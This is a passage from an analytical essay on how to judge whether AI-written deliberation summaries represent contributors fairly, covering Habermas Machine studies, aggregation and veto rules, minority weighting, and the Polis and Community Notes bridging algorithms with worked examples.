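|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, contributors | Personal agreement with the draft | Agreement |
| Tessler and colleagues, outside raters | Whether the draft was a fair summary and included the minority view | Fairness, judged by people with no stake |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Whether the summary reflected the rater's perspective | Own view, judged by people not summarized |
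| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Whether it was balanced on the issue | Fairness, but to the issue |
| Fulay and colleagues | Trust, compliance, understanding, feeling heard | None, since these concern a decision |

None of these items puts the own-view question to the people summarized. An organizer who wants to apply the endorsement criterion could ask:

1. Here is what you wrote. Does the draft state your view correctly? If not, which words are wrong?
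2. Here is what everyone else wrote, with the number of people who hold each view. Does the draft treat all of them fairly, including those you disagree with?
3. Do you personally agree with what the draft recommends, if it recommends anything?

Only the first two questions count towards endorsement. The third lets people who dislike the conclusion say so, which may keep their dislike out of the other answers, although that is a guess. If nearly everyone who disagrees with the conclusion calls the draft unfair, and nearly everyone who agrees calls it fair, then contributors are probably rating the conclusion even when asked about fairness.

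It helps to ask contributors which words are wrong, because a contributor can accept a long text without examining the one clause about her. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) argues that endorsement is not enough unless participants can also trace, contest and reshape how a text represents them. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause to the contributions behind it and letting each participant challenge up to three clauses per round, or more if she belongs to an underrepresented group. The paper reports no experimental results for this design, but even a small consultation could run the clause-by-clause challenges by hand.

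### How far opinions moved

The own-view question assumes that a contributor has a stable view to compare with the draft. In the Habermas Machine experiments, views moved.

Tessler and colleagues measured division within a group as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Over a session, this score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in three sets of groups, or about 8 on average. One person switching to the majority adds 40 points in a group of five, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

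The initial majority grew more often (in 29 to 32% of rounds) than the minority did (in 20 to 26%).

Every group in the virtual citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, and opinion tended to move in one direction on five of them. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The signs of movement were weaker on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

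After each round, participants also reported whether their view had changed. They reported no change 60.3% of the time and a move closer to the group opinion 30.1% of the time. Yet in 66.6% of rounds, they preferred the final group text to their own opinion as an expression of their current view. These figures must overlap, so in at least 27% of cases, someone who reported no change of view still preferred the group's words. Participants had only five minutes to write their own opinion, so the machine may simply have expressed the same view better.

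People's reports of whether they have changed their minds are not very reliable, so it is better to ask for their position twice than to ask whether it has changed. In the losers' consent study, participants who had explored the chart were somewhat more likely to report that their stance had shifted, but Fulay and colleagues found no significant effect on the positions they gave before and after.

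### Learning from others, or persuasion by the text

Contributors may have changed their views because they learned something. Each had written alone, and the drafts included considerations that others had raised. Someone who had thought only about a patient's right not to know might read about a patient who lost her last good months because nobody told her how few she had left. If that changes her mind, her endorsement of the final text is informed.

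Alternatively, the summary's wording, emphasis or apparent authority may have moved people towards its position. Their endorsement would then be partly a result of reading the summary, and a slanted summary could pass because it had shifted its readers' views enough for them to accept it.

Tessler and colleagues had a further 372 people in 75 groups do a similar exercise, but rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their division score changed by only half a point, toward less agreement, and this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. So contact with other people's views does not explain the shift by itself. Similarly, in the losers' consent study, people who used the chart opened four profiles and listened to six minutes of recordings on average, and their measured support for the policies barely changed.

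Both results fit better with persuasion by the text, but they do not rule out learning, because five separate paragraphs are harder to learn from than one text that arranges the arguments and shows where they conflict. The machine was not essential, since Tessler and colleagues saw similar convergence, in an exploratory analysis, in rounds where the human mediator's draft beat the machine's.

They also tested whether slanted drafts persuaded people. They converted each text into a set of numbers that placed it between "agree" and "disagree" on the issue, then checked whether groups moved further when more of their drafts leaned one way. They found no significant relationship, either for drafts leaning towards a group's majority or, in the assembly, for drafts leaning towards "agree". This counts against a crude bias in the model. But the measure accounted for only 41% of the variation in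 the positions people reported, and it might not detect a draft that leaves out an opponent's best argument or makes one side sound more reasonable.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested more directly whether short AI summaries can move opinion. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health topics, with either no AI summary or one that stressed benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers of the benefit version had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable, and readers of the harm version 0.27 less favourable. The harm version also lowered support for related policies by 0.23, but the benefit version had no significant effect on policy support. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle. The benefit version had a stronger effect on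 people who trusted AI more or knew less about the topic.

These readers had no part in writing the summary and no group to agree with, so the text could change their views without any deliberation. Persuasion is therefore a realistic possibility in the Habermas Machine too. We can't assume the effect would be the same size, because Xu and colleagues made their summaries one-sided on purpose, while the machine was designed to find common ground. Contributors who have just written down a reasoned opinion may also be harder to persuade than people looking at a search page, although they have more reason to read the text closely.

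The role of trust supports Henrik Skaug Sætra's concern, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), that participants may examine an AI-generated statement less critically if they assume it is neutral. He also objects that the Habermas Machine study measured agreement but not whether people came to respect, trust or understand one another. Without that information, it is hard to tell real consensus from an "illusion of consensus".

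Other critics reject consensus as the target. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether the process is morally inclusive. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's designers misread Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher they named it after. On his reading, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement but does not expect them to reach it, and even calls consensus "unattainable". The machine does not allow a discussion to end with the discovery that two positions are irreconcilable. He also argues that the designers treat people's preferences as if they formed outside the process. Any reflection the machine prompts comes from texts chosen to maximize support, but he thinks it should come from people giving one another reasons in public.

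The measured shifts show that preferences changed during the process, but they don't answer his complaint, which is about what caused the change. If a system selects texts that it predicts people will agree with, and people then move towards those texts, a rise in agreement is weak evidence that anyone found the others' reasons convincing.

His objection to consensus is strongest against the agreement question, because an accurate report of a deadlock may score badly on it. The objection is much weaker against the own-view and fairness questions. The widower and a woman who thinks he is dangerously wrong can both answer yes to those questions about draft C without conceding anything.

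### Asking before, during and after

Before contributors see a draft, they can record their position and name anything a summary must include to represent them. The widower might write, "It has to say that this is the patient's decision." Anyone can later check the final text against that sentence, even if the widower has changed his mind or stopped answering emails. The summary also can't have influenced his answer. But he can't yet judge whether the summary is fair to others, and he may ask for something that seems unimportant once he has read their answers.

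During the process, the best time to ask the own-view question is at the first draft. Contributors' views have had little time to change since they wrote them down, and the writer can still correct mistakes. The Habermas Machine already collects ratings and critiques at this stage, so the question would add little work. Asking for people's positions again here would also help. Tessler and colleagues measured positions before and after a whole session, which covered three issues, so these measurements cannot show whether the first draft, the critiques or the revised draft changed people's positions.

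Contributors can best answer the fairness question *after* the final revision, when they have seen the most. But by then the text has also had the most time to influence them, and "your own view" could mean the view they gave or the one they hold now. Suppose the discussion persuades the widower that the assistant should ask first. Draft C correctly counts him among the seven who wanted the assistant to wait for a request, but he may say no if asked whether the draft states his view. He might say yes to a faulty draft that counted him among those who wanted the assistant to ask first.

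Contributors may change their minds after they write, so the organizer can ask separately whether the summary matches "the view you wrote on 3 March" and whether it matches "your view today". Which answer matters depends on what the summary is meant to be. A report on the submissions to a consultation has to match what people submitted, while a statement that a group will act on should match what its members think now. Including the number who changed their minds would let readers see how much the process itself contributed.

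Contributors should also answer before they learn what the developer has decided, because the outcome can affect whether they feel heard. One participant in the losers' consent study told Fulay and colleagues that when a vote went their way "they must have listened", but that they would not feel heard if the vote failed. Asking the losing side again after the decision is a useful test of the process, but those answers should not replace the earlier ones.

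With enough contributors, an organizer can test whether drafts persuade people by writing two that are equally accurate but differ in emphasis, and showing each to a random half of the contributors. If both groups accept their own draft, and each moves towards the emphasis it was shown, the organizer cannot use endorsement to decide which emphasis is fair. In the search experiment, the two versions left readers about half a standard deviation apart. An organizer would need roughly 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Two careful drafts would probably produce a smaller difference, and if it were half as large, each group would need about 250 people. Twenty contributors are far too few for this test, so with a group that small, the main safeguard is the answers recorded before anyone saw a draft.

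## How a majority can pass a summary that a minority rejects

Once contributors have answered, the organizer has to turn their answers into a verdict, and two ways of counting can give opposite verdicts on the same ratings. Take a smaller group that is discussing the same question about survival odds. Six of its ten members want candour, so they think the assistant should volunteer the odds. The other four want it to let the patient choose whether to hear them. The group receives three drafts:

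> M. The assistant should tell seriously ill users their survival odds, because people need the truth to plan the time they have left.

> V. The assistant should handle survival odds honestly and with sensitivity to each patient's needs.

> D. We disagree. Six of us want the assistant to volunteer the odds, because people need them to plan. Four want it to let patients choose whether to hear the odds, because people have a right not to know.

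Draft M states the majority's view, V is vague, and D reports the disagreement with the size and reasons of each camp. The organizer asks, "How well does this summary represent your view?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and counts 5 or more as acceptance. Suppose the contributors answer like this:

| | M | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six for candour | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
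| Four for patient choice | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 4 |
| Average | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Total acceptance | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Acceptance in the less satisfied camp | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Lowest single rating | 2 | 6 | 4 |

M has the highest median because the median depends only on the middle ratings, which are 7s from the six. The four could have given M a 1 each without changing it. Their 2s do lower the average, but the 7s offset them enough that M averages 5.0, the level that counts as acceptance, although nobody gave it a 5.

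M beats both V and D by 6 to 4 in head-to-head votes, so a Schulze election picks M. The same method chose the compromise draft, Ask, in the election among twenty people, but only because no draft there was the first choice of more than half. If more than half of a group ranks one draft first, that draft beats every other draft head to head, and the Schulze method must elect it however much the rest of the group dislikes it. Adding better drafts doesn't change this, so if the four had agents on the platform that Low and colleagues describe, the agents could put D on the ballot, but D would still lose to M.

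V has the highest average and the highest minimum rating because it says too little for anyone to object to. If the organizer throws V out as too vague, the choice is between D and M, and D's average is only a tenth of a point higher. M's average would be higher if one of the six had given D a 3 instead of a 5. With seven people for candour and three for patient choice, M's average would rise to 5.5 while D's stayed at about 5. An average therefore gives weak protection to a small camp that strongly rejects a draft.

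### Average and worst-off rules

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes the philosophical dispute behind this choice. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what people would agree to if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximize average welfare, and Rawls that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Someone choosing between drafts M and D without knowing which camp she would join would have six chances in ten of rating M a 7 and four in ten of rating it a 2. By Harsanyi's rule she would be almost indifferent, because M's average rating is 5.0 and D's is 5.1. She would clearly prefer D by Rawls's rule, since its lowest rating is 4.

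Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe the predecessor of the Habermas Machine, which covered both rules with one formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the n group members, and α sets how much inequality counts against a draft. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, low scores pull W down more, until at infinity W equals the lowest score. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the nth root of the product of the scores replaces it.) Applied to the ten contributors' ratings, it gives:

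| α | M | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 1 (product) | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Infinity (lowest rating) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

D hardly changes until α is very large, while M falls quickly. Even a moderate setting would separate them.

In practice, the rule used to choose a draft made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had their system choose drafts under three rules (average, product and lowest score) and asked groups to rate the results. They expected each rule's draft to do best by its own standard, but none did. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, the draft chosen for its average had a higher lowest rating than the draft chosen to please the most dissatisfied member.

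Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing for the average already raised the lowest ratings, which left little for the other rules to add. The example shows how this can happen, since every value of α picks V when V is available. Prediction errors may also have contributed to the null result. Averaging five members' scores smooths out individual errors, but the lowest score is a single prediction, which may be lowest only because the model got that person wrong. The null result is therefore some evidence that the rule matters little when the drafts are already compromises and a model predicts the ratings. It is much weaker evidence about a choice between M and D based on real ratings.

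The same study has one of the few published figures for unanimous acceptance. Groups started out divided over the question in about half the rounds. In 41% of those divided rounds, everyone rated a draft chosen for its average score "somewhat agree" or higher, compared with 32% for the same model without the selection step. These are decent results for groups of four or five with a 2022 model, but in most of the divided rounds at least one person still didn't agree with the draft.

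More recent work directly optimizes a statement for the least satisfied person. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) build a statement a word or part of a word at a time, searching possible continuations for the text that scores best with whichever contributor likes it least. Their method improved the worst score compared with the Habermas Machine. However, a contributor's score is the probability a language model assigns to the text given her opinion. People did not rate the statements, so the improvement is only in predicted endorsement.

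*What is the general Welfare?* points out that a worst-off rule ignores how well everyone above the minimum is doing. A draft with nine 7s and one 4 would tie with a draft that all ten contributors rated 4. The rule also lets one contributor hold down the score of any draft by rating it 1, sincerely or not.

### A veto in proportion to size

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose something between majority rule and a veto for everyone. They call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" and say a system that claims to find common ground should guarantee minorities some influence in every group. Their proposal uses the *proportional veto core*, introduced by Hervé Moulin in 1981. A set of contributors can block a draft if they all prefer a large enough share of the other drafts to it. Larger sets need a smaller share. For example,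 40% of the contributors can block a draft if they all prefer more than 60% of all the drafts to it. The core consists of the drafts that no set of contributors can block.

In the example, the four all prefer V and D to M. That is two of the three drafts, or 67%, which is enough for them to block M. The six all prefer M and V to D and need only 40%, so they can block D, leaving only V. If the organizer had already thrown V out, the four would prefer only one of the two remaining drafts to M, which isn't enough to block it. The six could still block D, so M would win again.

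A minority's veto under this rule therefore depends on which drafts are in the pool. If a language model writes 16 drafts, the four can block M when they agree that ten of the others are better, but not if the model has written seven drafts that all resemble M. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the source of the drafts must itself be broadly acceptable to the voters. That moves part of the fairness problem to the choice of model and prompt, where contributors usually have no say.

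The proportional veto is much better than the Schulze method at removing an occasional bad draft. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. Suppose a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable. The Schulze method resists duplicates, so the 99 near-copies count for little more than a single rival, and the insult wins. Under the veto, even 2% of contributors could block the insult, since they prefer 99% of the statements to it.

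Chooi and colleagues also ran simulations using statements and preferences that ChatGPT generated for varied invented people. The Schulze method sometimes picked statements well outside the veto core. We don't yet know how often that would happen with real contributors, though it probably depends on how divisive the question is. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of veto rules with an adjustable setting that balances majority power against minority protection, so an organizer wouldn't have to use Moulin's exact proportions. Someone would still have to choose the setting, preferably before seeing which draft it favours.

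### How much weight minorities received

The Habermas Machine uses a majoritarian rule, so its statements might neglect minorities. Tessler and colleagues tested this in 2024 by estimating how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement's position.

They used the same scale from "disagree" to "agree" as in their test of slanted drafts. To build it, they wrote one sentence in favor of each proposal and one against, used a program called Sentence-T5 to convert each sentence into 768 numbers, and drew a line between the two results. They then estimated which mixture of the members' opinions best matched the group statements, and added up the minority's share of the mixture. If four members are at 0 on the scale and the fifth is at 1, a statement at 0.2 gives the fifth member a weight of 0.2, which equals her share of the group.

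Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight in the first drafts was 0.29, and it rose to 0.36 in the revised drafts, with a standard error of 0.03. Tessler and colleagues think the first draft appealed to the majority, and that critiques from the minority then moved the revision towards their view. This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply write up the majority's view and ignore everyone else. It is also a second reason to have the critique round, besides contributors' preference for revised drafts.

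But the measure captures only where a text falls between yes and no. Draft V would probably fall near the middle, which would give the four a weight of about 0.5. That is more than their 40% share of the group, even though V never mentions their reason. A text could also move towards the minority's position by adopting an argument that nobody in the minority made. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue, which can't be described as a mixture of the original opinions.

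The weights are also averages over many groups, and Chooi and colleagues object that an average guarantees nothing to any particular minority. A weight of 0.29 could mean that every minority received its share, or that some received far more and others almost nothing. And a weight doesn't measure whether the minority accepted the text. The researchers had endorsement ratings from the same people, so they could have answered that question more directly by reporting acceptance separately for majority and minority members.

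Although revised drafts gave minorities extra weight, opinion moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority. In the 77% of rounds that began with some disagreement, people's ratings also shifted on average towards the majority's position. The extra weight and the shift are compatible, because a text that takes a minority seriously may be more persuasive to its members. A rise in minority acceptance may therefore come partly from people who no longer hold the minority view.

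In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues had the system write some drafts from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling anyone. Contributors whose opinions it omitted agreed with the draft 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than those whose opinions it included, but rated its quality about the same. So people can withhold agreement from a well-written text that leaves them out, as the endorsement criterion requires. But the difference is small, so many omitted contributors probably still accepted the draft.

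### Newer models and unusual opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models, mostly from 2025, and found that all covered minority opinions less well than other opinions. It used two definitions of a minority.

In the first test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most people in the United States. DeliberationJudge, the trained model that predicts human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Scores were lower for people who said their view differed, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI has changed their lives. Given how the researchers converted ratings to this scale, 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point scale, which could easily turn an acceptance into a refusal.

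The second test used a program to find opinions with unusual content, and produced the gap of about 0.04 mentioned earlier. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models, which included very small systems and the leading ones of 2025. The same judge scored every summary, so the gap may come from the judge. If it doesn't, the narrow range suggests that better models won't remove the gap without a change of method.

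Neither definition identifies a camp like the four. People who called themselves a minority were comparing themselves with the whole country, so they may have been in the majority among contributors. On tariffs, the program searched for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and undecided people. It would flag a supporter with an unusual reason, such as the contributor who valued tariffs for restarting conversations about race, but not a typical member of a small opposing side. The two methods rarely identified the same people. The study therefore shows that summaries probably serve unusual contributors worse, but it doesn't show how they treat an outnumbered camp whose members all give the same ordinary reason.

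### Thresholds and missing answers

Total acceptance depends heavily on which ratings count as a yes. In the example, moving the line by one point turns D from a success into a failure:

| What counts as acceptance | M | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 or more | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 6 or more | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| 5 or more, leaving out anyone who gave a 4 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

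The last row uses Bakker and colleagues' formula for measuring support for a draft. It divides the number of people who agreed by the number who agreed or disagreed, which leaves out neutral answers. D therefore scores eight out of eight, although two people did not accept it. Under the endorsement criterion, a neutral answer (a 4) should stay in the total and count as non-acceptance, because a contributor who is neutral about whether a text represents her has not accepted it.

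An honest report of a dispute is likely to get many lukewarm ratings, so whether it passes depends more on the choice of threshold than it would for a text that people love or hate. The organizer should set the threshold before collecting answers and publish the full distribution of ratings. A yes-or-no question avoids the problem but gives less information about how strongly people feel.

A second threshold sets the share of contributors who must accept a draft for it to pass. Raising it protects minorities only up to a point. If everyone in the larger camp accepts a draft and nobody in the smaller one does, total acceptance equals the larger camp's share of the group. A two-thirds requirement would stop M here but not in a group split seven to three. Even with an 80% requirement, sixteen of the twenty people in the original example could pass a summary that all four "ask first" people reject.

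Missing answers can hide the same problem. If two of the four stop replying before they rate M, its acceptance rises from 60% of ten people to 75% of eight. If all four stop, it rises to 100%. People who feel that a process has ignored them have an obvious reason to drop out, so organizers shouldn't assume that dropouts are spread evenly across camps. Tessler and colleagues' charts of groups becoming less divided include only rounds where all five members were present both before and after, which makes the comparison cleaner but excludes any group that a member left.

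The safest way to measure acceptance is as a share of everyone who contributed an opinion, with missing answers shown separately. Suppose that in the smaller camp one person accepts a draft, one refuses and two don't reply. Acceptance is 50% among those who answered, but it could be from 25% to 75% for the whole camp. If the draft passes only if the missing people are counted as accepting it, the organizer needs to contact them before claiming that their camp accepts it.

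### Reporting acceptance by camp

An organizer should never publish a total acceptance rate without the rate in each camp. In a group of six and four, "80% accepted" could mean that all six accepted the draft and two of the four refused it, or that all four accepted it and two of the six refused. D's 80% came from one refusal on each side. A developer would have good reason to treat these three results differently, but from the total alone can't tell them apart. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting a consensus statement as unanimous, and a high total makes that mistake easier.

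The organizer should assign people to camps by the positions they recorded before seeing any draft. Suppose one of the four people for patient choice reads M, comes to favour candour and gives M a 7. If the organizer groups people by final opinion, all seven people for candour support M and none of the three for patient choice do. If the organizer groups them by original opinion, all six people for candour support M and so does one of the four for patient choice. The second grouping shows that M gained a supporter from the other side, and it keeps her in the camp whose view the summary was supposed to represent.

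Counts are better than percentages for small camps, since one answer changes the rate in a camp of four by 25 points. A report on draft D might read: "We asked contributors how well the summary represents their view. Five of the six who wanted candour and three of the four who wanted patient choice rated it 5 or more out of 7. All ten answered." The same report on draft M would have to give six of six and none of four.

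## Requiring acceptance from opposing camps

When endorsements are reported by camp, a reader can see that none of the four people for patient choice accepted draft M, but M can still win if the draft is chosen by election. Bridging changes how the draft is chosen, because a text scores well only if people who usually disagree with each other accept it. Ovadya and Thorburn contrast this with the usual ranking on social media, which puts a post high in someone's feed if similar users liked it, whatever dissimilar users thought.

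Polis and Community Notes both use bridging. Polis sorts participants into camps and combines the camps' rates of agreement. Community Notes skips the sorting and estimates how much of a note's support comes from people who share its slant.

### How Polis scores a statement

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the calculation. Participants see one another's statements one at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software then takes four steps:

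1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" is 1, a "disagree" is −1 and a "pass" is 0. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements and fills the remaining gaps with the average vote on the statement.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the rows differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
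3. It divides the map into camps by k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of *k* centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle. It tries two, three, four and five camps and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each camp that agrees and multiplies these shares together.

Small and colleagues call the result *group-aware consensus*, and it is also known as *group-informed consensus*. If *A* of the *N* people in a camp who voted on a statement agreed with it, the camp's estimated share is

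(A + 1) / (N + 2)

and the score is the product of these shares over all camps. The added 1 and 2 make the share one half when nobody in the camp has voted, and keep one or two votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. *N* includes people who passed, so a pass counts as non-acceptance, like a neutral rating of a summary.

Here is the formula applied to the ten-person group, with a rating of 5 or more as agreement:

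| Draft | Six for candour | Four for patient choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (majority's view) | 7/8 | 1/6 | 0.15 |
| D (reports the disagreement) | 6/8 | 4/6 | 0.50 |
| V (vague) | 7/8 | 5/6 | 0.73 |

M won the Schulze election but comes last here. A camp's share cannot exceed 1, so extra support in the larger camp can't make up for rejection in the smaller one. M scores as high as 0.15 only because the group is tiny. If 600 and 400 people voted in the same proportions, M would score about 0.002 and D about 0.62. V would still come first, at nearly 1, so bridging does not protect against blandness.

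The score is useful for ranking drafts that the same people have rated, but it has no natural pass mark. A statement that 90% of every camp accepts scores about 0.81 with two camps and 0.59 with five, so whether it meets a pass mark of 0.7 depends on how many camps the software found.

The product can also be higher for a lopsided statement than for one that a majority in every camp supports. With two large camps, a statement with 95% support in one and 50% in the other scores about 0.48, while a statement with 65% support in both scores 0.42. An organizer who wants a clear majority in every camp should directly check the lowest support rate among the camps.

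### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, used Polis to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. About a thousand adults in the United States voted on statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own. Polis sorted the participants into two camps. The organizers built the list from statements with high group-aware consensus, which excluded statements with little support overall and statements that only one camp supported.

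Requiring acceptance from opposing camps is a reasonable way to find principles that few people will object to, but it produces an incomplete summary of what the participants think. Suppose they had voted on whether the assistant should volunteer survival odds, and 90% of one camp but only 20% of the other had said it should. If both camps were large, that principle would score about 0.18. The opposite principle, that the assistant should wait to be asked, would probably score about as low. "The assistant should be honest and considerate" might score 0.9.

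Only the last of these would make the list, and a reader couldn't tell that people had proposed the other two. The developer would still have to decide whether the assistant gives the odds without being asked. A list chosen this way should therefore come with the divisive statements it left out and each camp's votes on them.

### How Community Notes scores a note

People who rate a proposed note choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, several of whom work on the system at X, give the model at its core:

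predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average level of ratings across the whole system.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is high for people who rate most notes as helpful.
- i_n is the note's intercept, which is high for notes that get better ratings than the other terms predict.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's factor and the note's factor. They place both on a single scale that runs from one viewpoint to its opposite.

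The last term, f_u × f_n, is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of the scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software uses only the ratings and searches for the numbers that reproduce them best, a technique called *matrix factorization*. No one specifies in advance what the scale means or where each rater and note belongs on it. The software also penalizes large numbers, so that a handful of ratings is less likely to produce extreme values.

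A simplified case shows why the note's intercept measures agreement across camps. Ignore the penalties, let μ and the rater's intercept add up to 0.2 for everyone, and place all raters at either +0.5 or −0.5:

| Who rates the note helpful | Average rating | Note's intercept | Note's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 at +0.5, none of 50 at −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| All 90 at +0.5, none of 10 at −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
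| Everyone on both sides | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first row, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for one side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the other, which matches the ratings exactly. The same numbers fit the second row, so a note that 90% of raters found helpful gets the same intercept as one that split them evenly. The intercept rises only when raters on the other side also find the note helpful.

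If the ten people at −0.5 had not rated the note, we could not tell from the ratings whether the ninety liked its quality or its slant. The model would attribute most of the support to slant, because it penalizes intercepts more heavily than factors. As Selvam and colleagues explain, even a large and unanimous coalition can't give a note a high intercept if its members all hold similar views.

X publishes a note when its intercept is above 0.40, which is a point on the model's scale, not a percentage of raters who agreed. The note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly slanted notes (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). A published note can stay up after its intercept falls to 0.39 (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*). The full system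 has further rules, including some against coordinated rating.

### What carries over to summaries

Neither system tests whether a summary represents the people it covers. Community Notes raters judge whether a note about someone's post is helpful. A note passes when raters with opposing views find it helpful, but a helpful note need not represent what either side thinks.

Polis comes closer because its voters are discussing their own views, but they vote only on single statements. Someone can agree with ten statements separately and still reject a text that combines them, because one of them takes up three sentences and an eleventh, which she cares about most, is missing. The votes also show only whether people agree with a statement.

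The Polis calculation also works for summaries. An organizer can show contributors a draft, ask whether it states their own view correctly, count the acceptances in each camp and put the counts into the formula. A group of ten is enough, and anyone can check the result by hand.

The Community Notes model suits small consultations less well because it needs many ratings from each person to place them on its scale. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) refitted the model following X's procedure and kept only contributors who had rated at least ten notes. A person reviewing a summary may see only two or three drafts.

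Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that X's published algorithm fails to publish many helpful notes when ratings are sparse. They ran the algorithm on simulated ratings of artificial notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes. In a more realistic simulation, where ratings covered fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of rater and note, it failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition they tested, although all the raters were honest. The two simulations differed in other settings too, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap. Unlike X, a small consultation can avoid sparse ratings by asking everyone to rate every draft.

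### How many notes pass

Few notes win approval from both sides. In data up to 1 June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful", 87.1% still needed more ratings, and the rest were "not helpful". The share of helpful notes has broadly declined since May 2024. Truong and colleagues put that share at 13.1% in March 2024 and 8.2% in May 2025, and report that Meta, which uses the same core algorithm, publishes about 6% of its notes.

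Published rates vary with what researchers count. Selvam and colleagues give 7.9% for all notes up to January 2025, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give 12.0% for data up to March 2025. The second figure is higher at least partly because it excludes notes that argue a post needs no correction. These make up about a quarter of all notes, and X doesn't show them to the public.

Some notes pass only temporarily. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later disappeared when their status changed. Similarly, an organizer who stops collecting answers as soon as a draft crosses the pass mark may record acceptance that would not have lasted.

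A note can fail to pass without dividing its raters. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) distinguishes notes that never receive the five ratings needed to leave their initial status from those that get ratings, but not from sufficiently diverse people. According to *Community Notes* (2025), 10.9% of notes reach "helpful" in languages with more than 1,000 notes, compared with 7.34% in languages with 100 to 999. The smaller communities probably have fewer people available to rate each note.

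AI has added to the shortage of raters. X now lets AI agents submit notes, and *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) concludes that the main bottleneck has moved from writing notes to evaluating them. Consultations could have the same problem, because a language model can produce a hundred drafts of a summary in minutes, and contributors will not read them all. If most contributors have not rated a draft, its failure to pass is very weak evidence that the camps would reject it.

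### Contested topics

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country and period, from a month before each election to a week after it. The table shows the percentage that reached "helpful":

| Election | Notes about the election | All notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
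| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

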